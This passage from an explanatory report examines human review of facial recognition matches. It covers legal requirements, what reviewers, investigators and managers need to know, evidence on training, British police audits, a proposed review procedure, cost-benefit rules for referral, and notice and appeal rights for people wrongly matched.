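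| EU police directive | Solely automated police decisions | A person, on request | Not specified | Ask for human intervention |
| UK Act of 2025 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | A person, usually on request | Not specified | Object, contest or complain |
| Washington State | Serious decisions by state and local agencies | At least one person | Training and authority to change the decision | Learn before a criminal trial that police used the system |
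| Maryland | Police searches | Police, who must find independent evidence | Training | Learn of the search as a defendant |
| Detroit settlement | Searches by the city's police | A supervisor, before a line-up | Training on the system's risks | Rely on a court to enforce the agreement |
| Australian requirement | Government biometric systems | A human operator | Not specified | Not specified |

An organisation can escape some of these rules by adding a reviewer. Under the GDPR, for example, a courier has stronger rights if an algorithm alone closes the account than if an employee has approved the closure. The courier's rights then depend on whether the employee's approval was symbolic, but the courier may not know who approved the closure or what they saw. The AI Act avoids this problem for remote identification, which it covers whether or not a person is involved, but it does not cover the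 courier's selfie check.

The American rules are less strict about who reviews a match, but some are stricter about evidence. In Lipps's case, requiring independent evidence would probably have helped more than adding a second reviewer. The weakness of this approach is that a court has to decide what counts as independent.

Most of the remedies also come too late for someone who is wrongly arrested. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, Article 86 of the AI Act will let people ask what part an AI system played in certain harmful decisions. This right depends on the high-risk classification, which has been postponed to December 2027. A defendant in Washington or Maryland should learn about a face search before trial, but may already have spent months in jail. The rules in the table that require review or other evidence before anyone acts help an innocent suspect most, because they do not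 depend on that person knowing about the match.

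## What must operators know, and how should review be organised?

The AI Act will require competent reviewers, but it does not specify what they must be able to do, which depends on the job. In a British police search, a specially trained operator reviews the candidate list and passes any match to an investigator, according to the government guide *Police use of facial recognition*. A manager, who may never see the faces, decides on the threshold, the training and the number of staff. A mistake by any of the three can lead police to detain the wrong person.

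### What each role has to be able to do

Before comparing two faces, a reviewer has to decide whether the pictures are good enough to compare. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometrics — Evaluation of examiner assisted biometric applications* (2015), a technical report from two international standards bodies, suggests that the screen could show information such as the number of pixels between the eyes, the angle of each head, the file's compression and a quality score from the system. These figures are useful because people's confidence is a poor guide to picture quality. In the experiment by Merino and colleagues, confidence hardly fell as the pictures became useless.

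The reviewer then compares the faces feature by feature, as facial examiners do, and has to be allowed to answer "I can't tell". ISO/IEC gives an example scale of five answers: match, suspected match, suspected non-match, non-match and no opinion. The two "suspected" answers keep information that a forced yes or no would lose, but they can slow the decision, make work for other examiners and influence whoever looks at the case next. The organisation has to decide in advance what follows from each answer, because the reviewer's doubt makes no difference if a "suspected match" leads to the same warrant request as a "match".

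An investigator has to treat the result as a lead and know what would count as new evidence, such as a work record, a phone's location or a number plate. The investigator's own comparison of the two faces does not count. Any doubts the operator has about the answer also have to reach the investigator.

A manager needs to read error reports with some suspicion. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* gives an incorrect alert rate of 0 for the three days at Holyhead, where police used one camera, a threshold of 0.64 and a watchlist of 1,942. The camera scanned only 2,038 faces, so the zero is almost no evidence of accuracy. Dividing 3 by the number of faces shows that the true rate could be as high as one false alert per 680 faces. Mansfield estimated one in 6,000 for a much larger watchlist and a lower threshold.

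An organisation could test each role with questions like these:

| Role | Question | A sound answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | The probe has 5 pixels between the eyes and the system reports a high score. What do you record? | No opinion. Software and people both fail at that resolution. |
| Reviewer | You have rejected nine of ten candidates. Must the tenth be right? | No. The person may have no record in the gallery. |
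| Investigator | The result says "93% match". How likely is it that this is the right person? | The score alone can't tell me. It depends on how often strangers score as high and on the other evidence. |
| Investigator | A witness then picks the candidate from a line-up. Do you have two independent pieces of evidence? | No. The resemblance that misled the software may have misled the witness. |
| Manager | The gallery grows from 180,000 to 19 million records and the threshold stays the same. What happens? | Each search returns roughly 100 times as many false matches on average. |
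| Manager | Reviewers accepted 98 percent of reported matches last month. Is that good? | I can't tell. The matches may have been right, or the reviewers may be approving everything. |

Someone could answer all six questions correctly and still be bad at comparing faces. No written test would have revealed the wide differences among the Australian passport staff. Reviewers need a second test with real faces, preferably lookalikes that the organisation's software has picked from its own gallery.

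### Does training make people more accurate?

The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group (FISWG), a US-based body of practitioners, writes the best-known guidelines for comparing faces. It recommends morphological analysis, in which the examiner works through a standard list of features, describes each one in both pictures and weighs the similarities and differences. It advises against relying on distances measured on photographs, because these change with the lens and the angle of the head. It also publishes training guidance for different roles. The guidelines are based on agreement among experienced examiners, which does not show whether courses that follow them improve accuracy.

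In *Do Professional Facial Image Comparison Training Courses Work?* (2019), Towler and colleagues tested people before and after training courses that organisations use. Courses lasting an hour or half a day did not make trainees more accurate, although 93 percent of trainees believed they had improved. Longer courses, of up to three days, improved accuracy modestly at best. A short course may therefore be worse than none if it makes a reviewer more willing to overrule the software or reassure an investigator.

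Narrower training worked better. In *Diagnostic Feature Training Improves Face Matching Accuracy* (2021), Towler and colleagues identified the features that facial examiners consider most useful, which were the ears and marks such as scars, moles and freckles. They then told untrained people to concentrate on those features. The instruction took only minutes and raised accuracy by about 6 percent.

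That gain is small compared with the differences between individuals, so an organisation would probably achieve more by selecting reviewers with a test than by training whoever is available. The choice of features also matters because face recognition networks often lose small marks, so a reviewer who looks for them may be using evidence that the score does not already contain. A hat or a blurred frame can hide these marks, and then the right answer may be "no opinion".

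Many users have had no training. In *Facial Recognition Services* (2023), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined seven law enforcement agencies that used outside facial recognition services. All seven had started without requiring training. The agencies that kept figures had run about 60,000 searches, nearly all before they required training. The FBI recommended training for one service but did not enforce it, and 10 of the 196 staff who had used the service had completed the course. The GAO did not establish how many of the searches led to the wrong person. Given what Towler and colleagues found, making the other 186 take a short course might not have changed the number of such errors much, though it could have taught them that a result is only a lead.

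### What the British audits found

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has been auditing how British police use face recognition. The ICO (2025) began with South Wales and Gwent and later published its findings on Essex and Leicestershire. ICO's *AI and biometrics strategy update March 2026* (2026) records that an audit of West Yorkshire Police was still under way. Winson's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff* reports that by August 2026 the ICO had made 107 recommendations to five forces, which accepted all of them in full or in part. Some recommendations concern the law and others good practice, so the total is not a count of breaches.

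In its account of the Essex and Leicestershire audits, the ICO says that forces must "fully understand the systems they rely on" and should routinely test for bias, which can come from the software's design, its training data or the choice of people on a watchlist. It also saw room to improve staff training. Leicestershire received a "reasonable" rating, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police trial*, but the ICO told it to ensure that its data protection and privacy staff had suitable technical training. These staff assess whether a system is acceptable, which they can hardly do without knowing what a threshold does.

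Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that compliance was better for live cameras than for searches of recorded pictures. Live deployments are planned, public events, which may make good paperwork easier. Searches happen at a desk, and searches like these led to the wrongful arrests in Detroit and Fargo. The police inspectorate also found gaps in the records of these searches. According to CaraComp, officers do not always log their use of the system, so a person could become a suspect with no record of why.

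The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint Assurance Review of the use of retrospective facial search technologies* (2025) found that Police Scotland's training concentrated on the technical process of running a search. The Commissioner recommended analysing what staff need to learn, including the law, ethics and the risks of the technology. Police Scotland ran 4,006 searches in 2023–24, and 81 of them, or 2 percent, produced a match or lead. Staff interviewed for the review agreed that the searches were useful, but the force did not collect data to show how effective they were. Without that data, it is impossible to tell how many of the other 98 percent were correct rejections and how many were missed suspects.

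These audits mainly examine who is responsible, what the policies say and whether staff receive training. The published findings do not measure how often operators catch a wrong candidate. In an ICO survey, 81 percent of people agreed that officers should manually review matches, but the police have not published how accurate that review is.

### A review procedure, step by step

Organisations have more control over the conditions of review than over the talent of their reviewers. The table sets out one procedure for reviewing a match that could lead to serious action. Experiments, mostly with untrained people, support some of the steps separately, but the whole procedure still needs a trial in a working office.

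| Step | What happens | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Blind first judgement | The reviewer compares the faces without the score, rank or verdict and saves an answer | Experiments on labels and on the order of fingerprint lists |
| 2. Independent second reviewer | Another person judges the same pictures without seeing the first answer | Experiments that combined separate answers |
| 3. Enough time | The reviewer can look again and use image tools | Experiments, with mixed results |
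| 4. Authority to reject | The reviewer can stop the action without a superior's consent | Professional judgement |
| 5. Written reason | The reviewer records similarities, differences and doubts | Professional judgement |
| 6. Separate evidence | The investigator finds something that doesn't depend on resemblance | The arithmetic of evidence and the record of wrongful arrests |
| 7. Planted cases | The manager inserts pairs with known answers | Professional practice |

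The software can enforce the first step by shuffling the candidates and hiding their scores until the reviewer has saved an answer. A reviewer who studies the probe and notes its features before opening the candidate's picture is also partly protected against the circular reasoning in the Mayfield case. After saving the answer, the reviewer may see the score, because seeing it helped people judge when to be cautious in the experiment by Mueller and colleagues. If the reviewer then changes the answer, both versions stay on file and a third person looks at the case.

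How an organisation combines two answers matters as much as having them. Untrained reviewers in the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues accepted 67 percent of the true matches and 21 percent of the hardest false ones. Suppose several such reviewers work independently:

- If two people must both accept, they let through 0.21 × 0.21, or about 4 percent, of the false matches, but only 0.67 × 0.67, or about 45 percent, of the true ones.
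- If a third person decides when the first two disagree, the team accepts about 11 percent of the false matches and 75 percent of the true ones.

Adding a third reviewer therefore makes both kinds of error less common than with one reviewer, whereas simply requiring two reviewers to agree reduces one kind but increases the other. Real gains would be smaller, because a close lookalike tends to fool everybody. The reviews must also be kept independent. If the second reviewer receives only cases that the first has accepted, they will know the first reviewer's answer, so the manager has to mix in some rejected cases.

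ISO/IEC notes that owners of systems in which true matches are rare sometimes plant known matches to keep examiners alert and to test them. At a passport gate, where impostors are rare, the planted cases would have to be mismatches. A good set contains both matches and mismatches, because otherwise a reviewer could pass by always giving the same answer. The true identities in these cases must come from a reliable source. ISO/IEC warns that a test's "correct" answers sometimes come from the same examination process it is supposed to judge.

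A few planted cases give only a rough estimate of how often a reviewer catches false matches. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 percent. With 80 of 100, the range narrows to between 71 and 87 percent. It is also uncertain how much planting cases improves alertness. In Fysh and Bindemann's third experiment, students received feedback on 70 pairs but still followed wrong labels later.

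The evidence on how much extra time helps reviewers is unclear. In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, seeing the machine's answer nearly made up for the lack of time. Extra time probably helps most when the reviewer has a method to apply. According to ISO/IEC, too many false alarms can overload an examiner and lead to poor decisions. A manager who cannot hire more reviewers can still give each case more time by raising the threshold or shortening the candidate lists.

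ISO/IEC considers the authority to override the system part of being an examiner. ICO's *Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) and surveillance* similarly says that human input must be active and have "a meaningful influence on the outcomes". But reviewers who freely overrule a system more accurate than they are make the results worse. The most useful power is therefore to stop an action and ask for another picture or a document, which does little harm if the reviewer is wrong.

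A written reason lets someone check the decision later, but it can be inadequate. The Fargo detective had reasons for accepting the match with Angela Lipps, but all of them concerned her appearance. A better form would also ask for the differences in appearance, with an explanation of each, and for other evidence connecting the person to the case. If the investigator has no such evidence, the match is a lead but not grounds for an arrest.

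### Which matches should a person see?

Few organisations could afford this procedure for every comparison. The usual compromise is a referral band, the two-threshold arrangement of a lights-out fingerprint search, in which a person sees only the scores in the middle. A simple rule can show where review is worth its cost:

refer when (machine error − reviewed error) × harm > cost of review

- Machine error is the chance that acting on the system's answer in this kind of case would be wrong.
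- Reviewed error is the same chance after a person has checked the case.
- Harm is the damage that one wrong action does.
- Cost of review is the staff time and delay for one case, in the same unit as the harm.

If reviewers only repeat the machine's answer, the two errors are equal, so the left side is zero and no amount of harm makes the review worthwhile. If reviewers add mistakes, the left side is negative.

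In the earlier border example, 100,000 travellers include 20 impostors and the gates only just meet the Frontex limits. Purely for illustration, we can assume that a check costs £3, refusing a genuine traveller causes £400 of harm, and admitting an impostor causes £20,000 of harm.

About one in 5 million travellers whom the gate accepts is an impostor. An officer who caught half of these impostors would reduce the chance of an error by one in 10 million, which is worth a fifth of a penny per traveller checked. Even if impostors chose their passports so well that the gate accepted one in ten of them, each check would be worth only about 21 pence, so the gate can open without review.

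The gate rejects about 5,000 genuine travellers and almost all the impostors. If its rejections were final, 99.6 percent of them would be wrong. An officer who cut that to 1 percent would save 0.986 × £400, or about £394 per rejected traveller. If the officer also admitted half of the impostors the gate had stopped, that would cost about £40 per rejected traveller, so review would still clearly be worthwhile.

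In the live camera example, 10 of 28 alerts were wrong, an error rate of 36 percent. Suppose that asking the person's name and checking a document before an arrest costs £50 of police time and reduces the error rate to 2 percent, and that a wrongful arrest does £10,000 of harm. The check then prevents an average of £3,400 of harm per alert (0.34 × £10,000). Even if only 1 percent of alerts were wrong and the check cut that to 0.1 percent, it would prevent £90 of harm per alert (0.009 × £10,000), which is still more than it costs.

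The prices are the weakest part of the calculation. Nobody can say what five months in jail cost Lipps in pounds, and whoever sets the figure for harm rarely suffers that harm. The rule is useful for deciding where to place staff, but it should not determine whether someone may be arrested without other evidence.

### Errors that never reach a reviewer

Using a referral band assumes that the system's mistakes fall in the middle range of scores. The National Physical Laboratory's results for the Cognitec algorithm show how far this is true. Suppose a police force accepted scores of 0.85 or above, refused those below 0.70 and reviewed the rest. No force is known to do this. The table shows roughly what would happen to 1,000 searches of each kind.

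| Search | Takes effect without review | Goes to a reviewer | Returns nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person has a record | 974 | 24 | 2 |
| The person has no record | 2 | 324 | 674 |
| The person has no record and is a Black woman | 12 | 704 | 284 |

The band removes a lot of work and catches most of the strangers. But even perfect reviewers could not correct the 2 false matches in the second row or the 12 in the third, because they would never see them. The third row is based on only 60 women, but it shows that confident errors may affect mainly one group.

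The referral rule does not solve this problem, because it estimates the machine's error from the score, and a stranger who scores 0.87 gets the same low estimate as everyone else with that score. Strangers who score this high are also probably the hardest for a person to recognise as strangers.

ISO/IEC expresses the same limit in its formulas for verification. When people review only those the machine rejects, they can lower the rate of false non-matches but leave the rate of false matches unchanged. If officers at the gates wrongly turned away 50 of the 5,000 genuine travellers referred to them, false rejections would fall from 5 percent to 0.05 percent, but any impostors the gates had accepted would still have entered the country.

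A partial remedy is to send reviewers a random sample of the confident decisions as well. This works well for revealing a serious fault but poorly for finding rare lookalikes. If one accepted match in 1,000 is false, a sample of 300 has a 26 percent chance of containing at least one false match, and raising that chance to 95 percent takes a sample of about 3,000. Reviewers would still have to notice the error, whereas a wrongly matched person would recognise it at once if told about the match.

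### What the affected person needs

Review should start with notice, because people can't challenge a decision they don't know about. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner reports that neither Police Scotland nor the Commissioner had received any complaints about these searches by January 2025. People who never learn that police searched for their face cannot complain about it, so the lack of complaints doesn't show that the searches were harmless. A useful notice states that a biometric result played a part, which pictures the system compared, who made the decision and how to dispute it. Police can have good reasons to keep a search secret while they look for a suspect. Those reasons are much weaker once the suspect is in custody, and notice at that point could let the suspect offer an alibi and avoid a night in a cell.

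The person also needs another way to prove who they are, and how fast it must work depends on what they stand to lose. A few minutes is reasonable at a border. At a ration shop, the alternative has to work during the same visit and can't depend on a phone the customer may not have. A courier needs an answer before losing a day's pay, so their account could stay open during a short dispute unless there is some other sign of fraud.

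Successfully challenging a decision does not by itself correct the record behind it. The mistake may be an old photograph, a wrong watchlist entry or a name attached to someone else's face. Copies may also survive in other offices, as a police report did in the Jacksonville case that Payne describes, so whoever corrects the original has to tell everyone who received the result.

An innocent lookalike is a harder problem because the record is accurate and the next search may return the same face. Police could add a note that they had already checked and excluded this person, but they would then be keeping more information about someone who has done nothing wrong. If police have no lawful reason to hold the picture, deleting it is better for the person than adding a note.

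The last requirement is an appeal to someone who has not seen the first result. This is difficult to arrange because an appeal itself suggests that the system reported a match or refused one. One way is to divide the task between two people. A new reviewer receives the two pictures in a batch of others, without being told which pair is disputed, and records an answer. A second person then weighs that answer together with any evidence the affected person has supplied, such as a document, a work rota or another biometric. Under this arrangement, Lipps's bank records would have reached someone with the power to act on them, regardless of how similar the faces looked.

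Successful appeals should go back to the manager who chose the threshold, with the score and both pictures. They are among the few records of errors above the upper threshold, but they will always undercount these errors because impostors who benefit from a false match do not appeal.
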